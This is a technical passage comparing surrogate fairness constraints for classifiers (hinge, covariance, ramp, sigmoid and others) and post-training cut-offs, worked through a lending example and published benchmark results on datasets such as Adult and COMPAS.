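When the classifier knows the applicant's group, the last limit becomes severe. λ can't exceed the lowest chance of repaying in group 1 or the lowest chance of defaulting in group 0. If one kind of applicant in group 1 has a 2% chance of repaying, λ can be at most 0.02. The cut-offs then move by at most one percentage point, from 50% to 51% in group 1 and to 49% in group 0. A lender that wants a larger correction needs a λ outside the range where the result holds.

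The problem is worse on a training set, because if no two people have identical features, p and q are either 0 or 1 for each record. For a defaulter in group 1, R is −λ/2, which is negative for any λ above 0. A model flexible enough to give each person a separate score could therefore lower the training objective without limit. In practice the lender has to restrict the model, for example by using a linear classifier or penalising large weights, so the consistency result no longer applies exactly.

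### Why both results are right

The hinge–hinge result is consistent with the criticism that a hinge constraint doesn't deliver fairness, because the two concern different problems. The result is about a signed penalty with a fixed λ, when the lender can choose any score for any set of features, whereas the criticism is about a tolerance on an absolute gap, usually with a restricted set of classifiers.

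In the two-neighbourhood example, adding a constant to f = wx lets the lender choose any pair of scores, so the set of classifiers is no longer restricted. With a tolerance of 1.1 on H, the program then has many equally good solutions. One gives scores of 0.05 and −0.05, with an equal opportunity gap of 1, and another gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4, with a gap of 0. The tolerance therefore doesn't rule out a large gap here, even without any restriction on the classifier.

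A signed penalty doesn't produce a small gap in this example either. With α and β both 0.5, the hinge–hinge risk is bounded below for every λ up to 0.8. When λ is below 0.6, the best scores are 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so the lender approves only group 1. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the scores are reversed and the lender approves only group 0. The demographic parity gap is 1 in both cases. Minimizing the exact combined risk leads to the same decisions, so the surrogate doesn't cause the gap. The signed penalty keeps rewarding an advantage for group 0 after group 1's advantage has gone. With a penalty on the absolute true gap, the lender would instead approve everyone or refuse everyone once λ passed 0.6.

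## Other surrogates and ways to do without one

A hinge constraint can fail because the hinge only loosely tracks the decision. A lender can replace the hinge with another function of the score, or it can keep counting actual decisions and change how it trains the classifier. The table shows several replacements for the hinge, computed on the four good payers among the eight applicants. Each row replaces the approval decision with a function of the score and gives group 1's average minus group 0's.

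| Stand-in for an approval | Gap | Gap with every score divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear: (1 + f)/2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Convex-concave: min(0, f) | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Ramp of width 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Hyperbolic tangent: tanh(max(0, f)) | 0.45 | 0.0075 |
| Sigmoid of 50f | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Three of the replacements match the true gap at the original scale. All of them shrink as the scores shrink, but the steeper ones shrink less.

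### Covariance and the linear loss

Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between a person's group and score:

covariance = average of (A − average A) × f(x)

Half of the good payers belong to group 1, so the first factor is 0.5 for group 1 and −0.5 for group 0. The four products are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, and the covariance is 0.25.

The linear loss of Donini and colleagues gives a gap of 0.5 for the same people, which is half the difference between the groups' mean scores. The two measures differ only in their units. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state the link:

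covariance = (n₁n₀ / n²) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, n is their sum, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores. With two people in each group, the factor is 4/16 = 0.25. If one group makes up 10% of the data, the factor is 0.09. A covariance limit of 0.01 lets the mean scores differ by up to 0.11 in that case, compared with 0.04 for groups of equal size.

Linear measures stay convex even after subtraction, and they add almost nothing to the size of the program. Unlike H, they can also reach zero. Donini and colleagues show that a linear gap of zero means the weights are at right angles to the difference between the two groups' average features among good payers.

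That condition can be costly. Suppose the good payers in group 1 earn 50,000 and 30,000 and have missed no payments. Those in group 0 both earn 30,000, and one has missed a payment. With the lender's weights, these features give the four scores in the example. On average, group 1 earns 10,000 more and has missed half a payment less, so a gap of zero requires

weight on income = 0.5 × weight on missed payments

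The two weights must have the same sign, so the lender can reward income only if it also rewards missed payments. With more features, the lender would have more freedom in choosing weights, but each exact constraint would still remove one direction from the choice. Donini and colleagues point out that a linear model can meet the condition through preprocessing. Here, the lender would replace its two features with one, missed payments plus half of income, and train as usual.

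Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, derive the same constraint from the counts. If every score f lies between −M and M, an approval counts for at most 1 + f/M. Substituting such bounds into a tolerance of Δ on the true demographic parity gap limits the difference in mean scores to M(Δ − 1). This limit is negative for every Δ below 1, so no classifier could comply, for the same reason that H is never below 1. In practice, users choose the limit freely. Zafar and colleagues, for example, set it by multiplying the unconstrained classifier's covariance by a number between 0 and 1.

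The constant b cancels out of the difference in means. This suits Olfat and Aswani, who want classifiers that are fair at every cut-off, but it also means that the constraint has the same value at fair and unfair cut-offs. When the lender adds the same amount to everyone's score, the linear gap among the good payers stays at 0.5 while the true gap moves between 0 and 0.5. Olfat and Aswani call the constraint "fairly weak" and add a limit on the difference between the groups' score variances. That limit isn't convex, and their algorithm finds only a local solution. Some large gaps also satisfy both limits, as in the earlier example with true positive rates of 0.99 and 0.01, where the two groups' means and variances are equal.

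### Convex-concave and paired constraints

For gaps in true positive rates, Zafar and colleagues use min(0, f), according to *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020). This function is 0 for everyone the lender approves and equals the score f for everyone it refuses, so one very high score can't hide a gap the way it can with the hinge demographic parity gap.

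One very low score can still hide a gap between groups. Suppose each group has ten good payers. The lender refuses one in group 1, who scores −1, and all ten in group 0, who each score −0.1. With accepted payers counted as 0, both groups average −0.1, so the surrogate gap is 0, but the true gap in refusal rates is 0.9.

The function is concave, and the difference between two concave averages is in general neither convex nor concave. The convex-concave procedure replaces the non-convex part of each constraint with its tangent at the current classifier. It solves the resulting convex problem, takes a new tangent at the solution and repeats. The final classifier can depend on the starting one.

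Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Fairly Accurate*, avoid the sign problem by squaring. They target the error-rate gap because their task is detecting which demographic groups a social media post is about, where both kinds of mistake matter equally. Their penalty is the squared difference between two groups' average cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. They describe a one-to-one mapping between this penalty and the gap in accuracy, but equal cross-entropy doesn't imply equal accuracy. If a group has two people and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 for each, it gets both right. If it gives 0.9 and 0.4 in another group of two, it gets one wrong, yet the average cross-entropy is the same because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4.

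*Fairness-aware Classification* keeps the problem convex by bounding the true gap from above and below. With hinge functions, the upper bound replaces each count with max(0, 1 + z) and the lower bound with min(z, 1), where z is f when counting approvals and −f when counting refusals. For the good payers, the upper bound is 2.0 and the lower bound is −0.25, while group 1's actual advantage is 0.5.

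These are H₁ and −H₀ for every classifier, because min(z, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z). The hinge pair from 2018 is therefore the same as the demographic parity version of H.

The paper also converts a surrogate limit into a limit on the true gap. Let D be the largest demographic parity gap that any classifier with these features could have. For the hinge pair, the paper's bounds simplify to:

- group 1's advantage ≤ H₁ − 1 + D
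- group 0's advantage ≤ H₀ − 1 + D

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the lender would have to keep both H₁ and H₀ at or below 1.05 − D. The larger of the two is always at least 1, so this is possible only if D is at most 0.05, in which case every classifier meets the tolerance anyway. A sign error in the paper's stated constraints obscures this conflict by making the limit on group 0's advantage too loose on both of the paper's datasets.

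A lender whose D is below the tolerance needs no fairness constraint. The classifier that reaches D approves exactly those people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group 1. The paper gives the example of a college that admits students on grades alone, where 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades. No admission rule based on those grades can have a gap above 0.03. D is rarely this small when records are detailed. It is 0.967 on the Adult data and 0.516 on a Dutch dataset.

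### Functions shaped more like a step

A function that stays between 0 and 1 limits how much any one person can move a group's average. SLIDE, the surrogate that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a ramp of width τ:

- 0 if f ≤ 0
- f/τ if 0 < f ≤ τ
- 1 if f > τ

With τ = 0.1, the two good payers in group 1 both count as 1, and the two in group 0 count as 1 and 0, so the ramp gap equals the true gap of 0.5.

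The ramp has the same flat stretches as the count. Only people who score between 0 and τ affect the gradient, and with τ = 0.1 no good payer scores in that range. With τ = 1, one person in each group does, so raising the constant b lifts both averages equally and leaves the gap unchanged, though changing the weights could alter it. The good payer who scores −0.5 has no effect on the gradient at either value of τ, even though approving that person would close the gap.

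The ramp isn't convex, so Kim and colleagues train from several random starting points and keep the fairest result. But the ramp is a difference of two convex functions, so the convex-concave procedure also applies.

In return, the ramp has a guarantee that the hinge lacks. As the sample grows and τ shrinks, the true gap of the trained classifier approaches the tolerance, provided the range of classifiers isn't too rich for the data. For simple models, τ can shrink in proportion to √(log n / n), which is about 0.03 for 10,000 people. The guarantee also requires the error from using the ramp to stay below a fixed multiple of τ. A classifier with tiny scores breaks this condition because it puts everyone in the narrow band near the threshold.

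After training, the lender can check the condition with a second ramp that rises from −τ to 0. If the two ramps give very different gaps, too many people are close to the threshold. Kim and colleagues suggest discarding the classifier if the difference exceeds 10% of its measured unfairness. For the good payers with τ = 0.1, both ramps give 0.5, so the classifier passes.

Padh and colleagues use tanh(c × max(0, f)), a smooth curve that starts at 0 and levels off at 1. A larger c brings it closer to the count but makes the gradient less useful. Like the ramp, it is flat for everyone the lender refuses.

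They also drop the penalty weight λ. Their method computes one gradient for the accuracy loss and one for each fairness measure, and divides each by that measure's starting value so that no measure dominates because of its units. It then finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of these gradients. A small step against this vector improves every measure at once, unless the vector is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all and training stops. This makes it easy to handle several sensitive attributes together, but the lender can't specify a tolerance in advance and has to choose from the classifiers that training produces.

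Khatti and colleagues do set a tolerance. They use either a sigmoid or a smoothed step, which starts as the piecewise line min(max(0, f + 0.5), 1). To remove the corners, they replace each max(0, z) with

½ (z + √(z² + μ))

where μ is a small positive number. They then multiply the scores by 50 before applying either function, which makes the curve much steeper. Without this scaling, the sigmoid gap for the four good payers is only 0.22.

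The constraint applies to a ratio of approval rates, as in the four-fifths rule, but the rates are calculated from the curve instead of from counts. The solver repeatedly approximates the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones. On the training data, it came close to the requested ratios with the steeper curves but fell well short with the plain sigmoid.

Training took longer with the steeper constraints. On the Adult data, training a small neural network on a laptop took an average of 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. Training a linear model on a smaller dataset of law students took about 11 minutes with each of the three.

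Khatti and colleagues also adapt the bound of Yao and colleagues for surrogates within γ of 0 or 1, but their limit on the true gap, ε + γ, is too small. If each group has one person, with surrogate values of 0.8 and 0.2, then γ is 0.2, the surrogate gap is 0.6 and the true gap is 1. This exceeds their limit of 0.8 but agrees with the corrected bound from earlier, ε + 2γ. A sigmoid of 50f is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 for anyone who scores at least 0.092 from the threshold. The bound is therefore useful if few people score closer than that, which the lender has to check.

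### Training against the real count

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, use a surrogate only where training needs a gradient. One player adjusts the classifier to reduce

accuracy loss + λ × surrogate unfairness

The second player adjusts λ based on the true gap. In a simplified version with a tolerance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, a true gap of 0.5 exceeds the tolerance by 0.4, so the player raises λ by 0.2. When the true gap falls below 0.1, the player lowers λ again.

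Shrinking the scores no longer pays off in the same way. It lowers H but not the true gap, so λ keeps rising.

The two players may never settle on a single classifier, so the theory covers a random mixture of classifiers saved during training. If the first player can optimise well enough, the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraint, and its accuracy is close to that of the best classifier that satisfies the surrogate constraint. The choice of surrogate therefore still matters. With H and a tolerance of 0.1, no classifier satisfies the surrogate constraint, so the theory guarantees nothing about accuracy.

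*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) needs no fairness surrogate. It turns the fairness penalty into a weight for each person and passes the weighted data to an ordinary learning algorithm.

Suppose the lender minimises the error rate plus λ times group 1's advantage in true positive rate. Multiplying everything by eight, the number of applicants, makes each mistake cost 1. Each group has two good payers, so approving one in group 1 adds 8λ/2 = 4λ to the cost, and approving one in group 0 subtracts 4λ. The weights are:

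| Applicant | Weight | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good payer, group 1 | 1 − 4λ | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Good payer, group 0 | 1 + 4λ | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Defaulter, either group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a person's weight is negative, the lender should treat them as having the opposite label. At λ = 0.3, the algorithm trains on group 1's good payers as if they were defaulters, with a weight of 0.2. After each round, the method measures the true gap, updates λ and trains again. To limit the gap in both directions, it keeps a separate penalty for each group's advantage.

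The proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best weighted classifier every time. Real algorithms usually minimise a surrogate such as the logistic or hinge loss, so the method still relies on a surrogate for accuracy. The lender also has to train a classifier many times, although it can use existing software unchanged.

This method also returns a random mixture, which may be fair only on average. Suppose one classifier approves every good payer in group 1 and none in group 0, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability gives every good payer a 50% chance of approval, so the mixture has a gap of 0. If the lender draws one classifier and uses it for everyone, the gap is 1. Drawing again for each applicant avoids this, but then two identical applicants can get different answers.

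### Setting cut-offs after training

A lender can also leave training alone and change only the cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues do this by choosing one for each group. As the earlier sections showed, lowering group 0's cut-off closes all four true gaps in the example. Raising group 1's cut-off to 1 closes them too, also with two mistakes in total, but the lender then grants two loans instead of six. Because both changes close the gaps, an unfairness measure gives no basis for choosing between them.

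One cut-off per group is enough to equalise either true positive rates or approval rates, at least when the scores are finely spread. Equalised odds requires two rates to match, so the lender may have to choose at random between two cut-offs for some applicants.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, work out the most accurate cut-offs for a given tolerance. Suppose group 1 has the advantage in true positive rate. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of all applicants who are good payers in groups 1 and 0. The lender should approve an applicant whose chance of repaying is above

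- 1 / (2 − λ/p₁) in group 1
- 1 / (2 + λ/p₀) in group 0

With λ = 0, both cut-offs are 50%. If p₁ and p₀ are both 0.25 and λ is 0.1, the cut-off is 62.5% for group 1 and about 42% for group 0. λ never needs to exceed p₁, because at that value the lender would approve nobody in group 1.

Their method first estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from one set of data. Using a second set, it finds which group has the advantage and raises λ from 0 until the measured gap is below the tolerance minus a safety margin. The measured gap normally falls steadily as λ rises, so the search is quick however complicated the original model is. The margin allows for the chance that the gap measured on the second set is smaller than the true gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap among new applicants is within the tolerance. This guarantee holds for any population, provided the sample is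 large enough for the tolerance.

The margin in the proof is very large. With δ = 0.05, it is about 189/√n for each group, where n is the number of that group's good payers in the second set. The theorem also requires the tolerance to be at least twice the total margin, so a tolerance of 0.1 would need about 57 million good payers in each group. Hou and Zhang say they didn't try to find the smallest possible margin. Their experiments instead use √(log(1/δ)/n), where n now counts all the good payers. With 610 good payers, this margin is about 0.07, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

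A simulation with this smaller margin tested five tolerances from 0.08 to 0.20, with 100 repetitions each. The 95th percentile of the true gap was within the limit for three of the tolerances and about 0.01 above it for the other two. The caution reduced accuracy. At a tolerance of 0.08, the average gap was only 0.043, and the error rate was 31%, compared with 25% at a tolerance of 0.20.

Hou and Zhang give a version for lenders that can't use group membership at decision time, which estimates it from the other features. Suppose λ and the shares are the same as before, and a good payer with certain features has an estimated 70% chance of being in group 1. The cut-off is then about 54% for everyone with those features, whatever their group.

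This version needs more data to reach the same accuracy. When the features are weak predictors of group membership, the lender may need a large λ to change the gap at all, and in the worst case the required λ is inversely proportional to the tolerance. Errors in predicting the group then matter more. The gap may also rise and fall as λ increases, so the lender may have to try a grid of values.

### How the methods compare

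In the table, "convex" refers to training a linear classifier, and the guarantees concern the true gap.

| Method | Convex? | Sensitive to score scale? | Guarantee on the true gap | Needs the group at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge measure H | yes | yes | none that rules out a gap of 1 | no |
| Covariance or linear loss | yes | yes | none from the limit alone | no |
| Convex-concave, min(0, f) | no | yes | none | no |
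| Paired hinge bounds | yes | yes | only if no constraint is needed | no |
| SLIDE's ramp | no | yes, for scores near 0 | in large samples, if few people are near the threshold | no |
| Hyperbolic tangent | no | yes, for scores near 0 | none | no |
| Steep sigmoid or smoothed step | no | yes, for scores near 0 | ε + 2γ on the training data, if nobody is near the threshold | no |
| Two-player training | no | surrogate yes, penalty weight no | close to the tolerance, for a random mixture | no |
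| Reduction to weighted classification | depends on the learning algorithm | no | close to the tolerance, for a random mixture | no |
| Cut-offs set after training | no, but only a search over λ | no | at a chosen probability, with very large samples | yes, except in the version that estimates the group |

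## Whether surrogates improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

In published tests, training with a surrogate constraint usually shrinks the true gap, but the loss of accuracy ranges from nothing to most of what the classifier had learned. A hinge constraint does about as well as a linear one and slightly worse than step-shaped surrogates. In the largest benchmark, no fairness-aware training method beat cut-offs set after training, which act on the true gap, but that benchmark didn't include a hinge constraint.

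### A hinge constraint compared with none

Wang and colleagues tested H on four public datasets: Adult (which has separate training and test sets), Drug (1,885 people), COMPAS (6,172) and Arrhythmia (452). The groups are men and women in Adult and Arrhythmia, and white people and everyone else in Drug and COMPAS. The researchers trained each classifier on data from 300 people and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives the average accuracy on test data, then the average equal opportunity gap with its standard deviation.

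| Dataset | No constraint | Hinge | Robust hinge | Linear | Robust logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Adult, gap | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Drug, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Drug, gap | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
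| COMPAS, gap | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Arrhythmia, accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Arrhythmia, gap | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

The unconstrained classifier is an ordinary support vector machine. The linear constraint comes from Donini and colleagues. The last column shows a fair logistic regression by Taskesen and colleagues that also guards against shifts in the data.

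The hinge constraint lowered the average gap on all four datasets. On Adult the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.03, with a loss of one percentage point of accuracy. On Arrhythmia it fell from 0.24 to 0.09 with no visible loss of accuracy, but on Drug it fell only from 0.15 to 0.12. The robust version reduced the gap further on every dataset except Adult, where it made the result more predictable. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues chose the robust version's radius with a rule that includes the true gap but tuned nothing in the plain hinge version.

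COMPAS is the exception, with a large loss of accuracy. Padh and colleagues report that a classifier that gives everyone the more common label is right about 54% of the time on almost the same records. The support vector machine therefore beats this constant classifier by ten points, and the hinge version beats it by three. Halving the gap removed 70% of the support vector machine's advantage over the constant classifier.

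A lender could also shrink the gap without any fairness training, by mixing classifiers at random. It would use the support vector machine for a share q of applicants, picked by lot, and give everyone else the same decision. Both the gap and the advantage over the constant classifier would then shrink to q times their original size. On COMPAS, cutting the gap from 0.23 to 0.11 needs q = 0.48, which gives an accuracy of 0.54 + 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.588. The same calculation for the other methods, using 0.76 as the constant classifier's accuracy on Adult, gives:

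| Method | Adult, actual | Adult, random mixing | COMPAS, actual | COMPAS, random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Robust hinge | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Linear | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Robust logistic | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Differences of 0.01 could come from rounding. Few lenders would want to use random mixing because it treats identical applicants differently, but a fairness method should still beat it. Both hinge versions beat it on Adult, but none of the four methods beats it on COMPAS.

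The tight tolerance may be partly responsible. An H of at most 1.1 keeps most good payers' scores between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is a straight line. Training then gives clear-cut cases as much influence as borderline ones, even though a support vector machine's main strength is ignoring clear-cut cases. A looser tolerance might have worked better on COMPAS, but Wang and colleagues used 1.1 on every real dataset.

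The training samples were also very small. The one from Adult had 300 people, although the dataset has over 100 times as many for training and the hinge program could have handled far more. Padh and colleagues reached 83% accuracy on Adult without a fairness constraint, using 10,000 people and a neural network. Protection against shifts in the data should matter most when samples are small, so the robust version's lead could narrow with more data.

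The standard deviations matter to a lender that trains its classifier only once. On COMPAS the hinge gap averaged 0.11, but a single run could easily have produced 0.06 or 0.16.

### Linear constraints and exact counts

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that H tracks the true gap better than a linear measure does, but only the Adult results clearly support this. If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error of each average would be a tenth of its standard deviation. The hinge and linear gaps would then differ by about six standard errors on Adult (0.04) and about one on COMPAS and Arrhythmia (0.01 each). The two gaps are the same on Drug.

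The two constraints also had different tolerances. The linear method's code sets a target linear gap of zero, while an H of 1.1 allows a linear gap of up to 0.05. The linear constraint was therefore stricter on the training data, yet it left a larger true gap on Adult. One possible reason is that H also penalises confident scores, which may make a classifier trained on 300 people less erratic.

Two tests on artificial data compare the hinge with the integer program that counts decisions. The first is a single run with 50 people for training and 150 for testing:

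| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, no constraint | 71.0% | 0.81 |
| Counts, fairness constraint | 57.1% | 0.10 |
| Hinge, no constraint | 65.7% | 0.71 |
| Hinge, fairness constraint | 58.4% | 0.15 |

The counting method gave a more accurate classifier than the hinge when neither was constrained. Under a fairness constraint, it gave a smaller gap between groups but slightly lower accuracy, so neither method is better on both measures. Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy moderate, though it is 14 points for the counting method and 7 for the hinge.

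The second test is more informative because it covers five tolerances for each method and averages 50 runs. At every level of the gap, the integer programs were more accurate than the hinge programs. This is the most direct evidence that replacing counts with hinges reduces accuracy for a given gap. However, the test used a population with two features and training samples of 50, and Wang and colleagues left the integer program out of the real-data tests because it was too slow to run repeatedly.

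Both hinge programs beat the linear constraint and the robust logistic regression in this second test. The linear constraint appears as a single point because its tolerance was always zero. A looser linear constraint might have matched the hinge programs at larger gaps.

### Bounded surrogates

Kim and colleagues compared the hinge with SLIDE, their ramp, on Adult, Bank Marketing and Law, a dataset of law students. They trained neural networks with one hidden layer and measured the demographic parity gap on three random splits of each dataset. To compare the gaps at similar accuracy, they chose the penalty weight for each surrogate that brought validation accuracy closest to a preset level.

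| Dataset | Hinge | Ramp | Linear | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 82.8% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Adult, gap | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Bank Marketing, accuracy | 90.1% | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| Bank Marketing, gap | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Law, accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Law, gap | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

The ramp had the smallest gap each time and the hinge came second, but the differences are tiny. The difference on Bank Marketing, 0.013 against 0.015, may amount to less than one decision. If the age groups are the ones Yao and colleagues use, the smaller group has about 400 people in each test set, so approving one more of them changes the gap by 0.0025.

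The last two columns also give an idea of how much these results can vary. The linear gap and the covariance differ only in units, so they should produce the same classifier when their penalty weights are suitably chosen. But on Bank Marketing their gaps were 0.016 and 0.029, and their accuracies differed by 0.7 points. That 0.013 difference in gap is larger than the ramp's lead over the hinge on any of the three datasets.

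The curves in the same paper are better evidence for the ramp than the table is. Kim and colleagues varied the penalty weight, averaged five runs and plotted accuracy against the gap. The ramp gave a better trade-off than the hinge throughout, on all three datasets. The curves matter on Adult because the hinge classifier in the table is 0.6 points more accurate than the ramp classifier, so the table alone can't show whether the ramp is a better surrogate or the two classifiers just reflect different choices of trade-off.

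The starting point of training seems to matter too. When Kim and colleagues began training with the ramp from a classifier already trained with the hinge, the gap was 0.016 on Bank Marketing and 0.014 on Law, no better than with the hinge alone.

The ramp also improved individual fairness, measured by how often a decision stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. This rate rose from 91.6% to 92.0% on Adult and from 98.5% to 99.0% on Bank Marketing. The difference was larger in another test on Adult, which changed whether the person was recorded as a spouse. In that test, 97.0% of decisions stayed the same with the ramp and 93.6% with the hinge.

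Yao and colleagues reached a similar result with linear classifiers on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. They compared the hinge with a linear surrogate, a log-sigmoid, a plain sigmoid and their own sigmoid with an adjustable parameter. At comparable accuracy, the adjustable sigmoid gave smaller demographic parity gaps than the hinge, linear and log-sigmoid surrogates, which have no upper limit. Its results also varied less from run to run.

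Yao and colleagues' second method repeatedly adjusts a surrogate during training to bring it closer to the true gap. This helped the hinge and the other unbounded surrogates but sometimes made classifiers trained with sigmoid surrogates slightly less fair. They explain that a gap close to zero on the training data may not be close to zero in the population, so matching the training data more closely eventually stops helping.

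The Adult dataset has about twice as many men as women, and the age groups in Bank Marketing are even more uneven. Balancing the groups, by dropping people from the larger or repeating people from the smaller, also reduced the gap for both a linear surrogate and the adjustable sigmoid, though accuracy sometimes fell. A lender can therefore get part of the benefit without changing its surrogate.

Both papers used the hinge demographic parity gap, and neither tested H. Their results are therefore a reason to avoid the hinge gap, especially in data with many extreme scores, but they are weaker evidence of how H would compare with a ramp or a sigmoid.

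### Neural networks with steeper surrogates

Padh and colleagues tested their hyperbolic tangent surrogate on Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and CelebA. The CelebA task is to use other recorded attributes to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph. They trained on 3,000 people for COMPAS and 10,000 for each of the others. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the demographic parity gap.

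| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.83, 0.19 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.20 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.82, 0.09 | 0.68, 0.04 | 0.81, 0.08 | 0.84, 0.06 |
| Linear | 0.82, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.17 |
| SearchFair | 0.76, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.02 | 0.83, 0.01 |
| Two-player training | 0.76, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.01 | 0.82, 0.01 |
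| Constant classifier | 0.76, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.00 |

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg proposed SearchFair along with their criticism of surrogates. The method uses a convex surrogate but adjusts the penalty weight until the true gap is small enough.

The most striking results are on COMPAS, where the hyperbolic tangent cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.04 with no loss of accuracy to two decimal places, while the other methods lost at least eight points. This also suggests that the heavy loss of accuracy in the hinge tests on COMPAS was avoidable. When Padh and colleagues targeted the equal opportunity gap, for which H is a surrogate, they got 67% accuracy and a gap of 0.08. The hinge constraint gave 57% and 0.11, but with a linear classifier and a tenth of the training data.

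The comparison is less clear on Adult, where SearchFair and two-player training closed the gap completely but were no more accurate than the constant classifier. The hyperbolic tangent kept nearly all the accuracy but removed only about half the gap. SearchFair and two-player training were also fairer and less accurate than the hyperbolic tangent on the Dutch data and CelebA. The clearest result against the hyperbolic tangent is for equal opportunity on the Dutch data, where both SearchFair and the method of Zafar and colleagues matched its 82% accuracy with a gap of 0.01, compared with its 0.03.

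Padh and colleagues also handled sex and race together. They scored each method by its hypervolume, which grows as the available trade-offs improve. On Adult, their way of combining gradients scored 0.60, compared with 0.30 for a network trained on the plain sum of the same losses and 0.31 for one trained without fairness terms. On COMPAS, the scores were 0.61, 0.55 and 0.34, in the same order. The first two networks used the same surrogates, so the large gap between them on Adult came from the optimisation method alone.

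Khatti and colleagues, who put steeper surrogates into constraints, trained their network on 26,048 people from Adult and their linear model on 16,638 law students. One constraint required the lower group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher group's, and they called the other "equal impact". These are the accuracies on the training data, which they report are similar on test data:

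| Constraint | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of approval rates | 90.1% | 81.4% |
| Equal impact | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| Both | 90.1% | 75.7% |

Khatti and colleagues conclude that models can satisfy fairness constraints without compromising accuracy. The results on Law fit this conclusion, but the ratio there was already between 0.7 and 0.8 before the constraint had any effect, so little needed correcting. On Adult, the ratio was between 0.3 and 0.4, and enforcing both constraints reduced accuracy to 75.7%, about what a classifier would achieve by refusing everyone.

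Constraints were easier to control than penalties. On the Law dataset, increasing the penalty's weight did not always reduce unfairness, and the penalty lowered accuracy more than the constraint did. Raising the ratio required by the constraint made the models steadily fairer. Neither test included a hinge, so the results support using steep surrogates with constraints but don't measure how much better these surrogates are than the hinge.

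### What makes a comparison unfair

The same surrogate can perform well or badly depending on the experimental setup. Padh and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 0.20 for a linear surrogate on Adult, while Kim and colleagues measured a gap of 0.016, both with 82% accuracy. The studies used different classifiers, training samples and ways of setting the strength of the constraint, and together these differences changed the gap by a factor of more than ten.

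Padh and colleagues took the results for competing methods from the paper by Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg. They matched the data, features and sample sizes, but trained their own method as a neural network with two hidden layers. If the network is better at predicting the labels to begin with, it can give up some accuracy for fairness and still be more accurate than the other methods. A better comparison of the surrogates would use the same network for all of them.

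Classifiers also differ in whether they use the sensitive attribute at decision time. Padh and colleagues include it among the features, as do Khatti and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues exclude it. A classifier that uses the attribute can adjust its decisions for each group directly and will often lose less accuracy in closing the same gap.

Another problem is that some comparisons report only one result per method. On the Drug dataset, the robust hinge has an accuracy of 0.79 and a gap of 0.06, while the robust logistic regression has an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.03. Either could be the better method at a different tolerance. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting accuracy against the gap over many tolerances, or by comparing accuracy at the same gap or gaps at the same accuracy.

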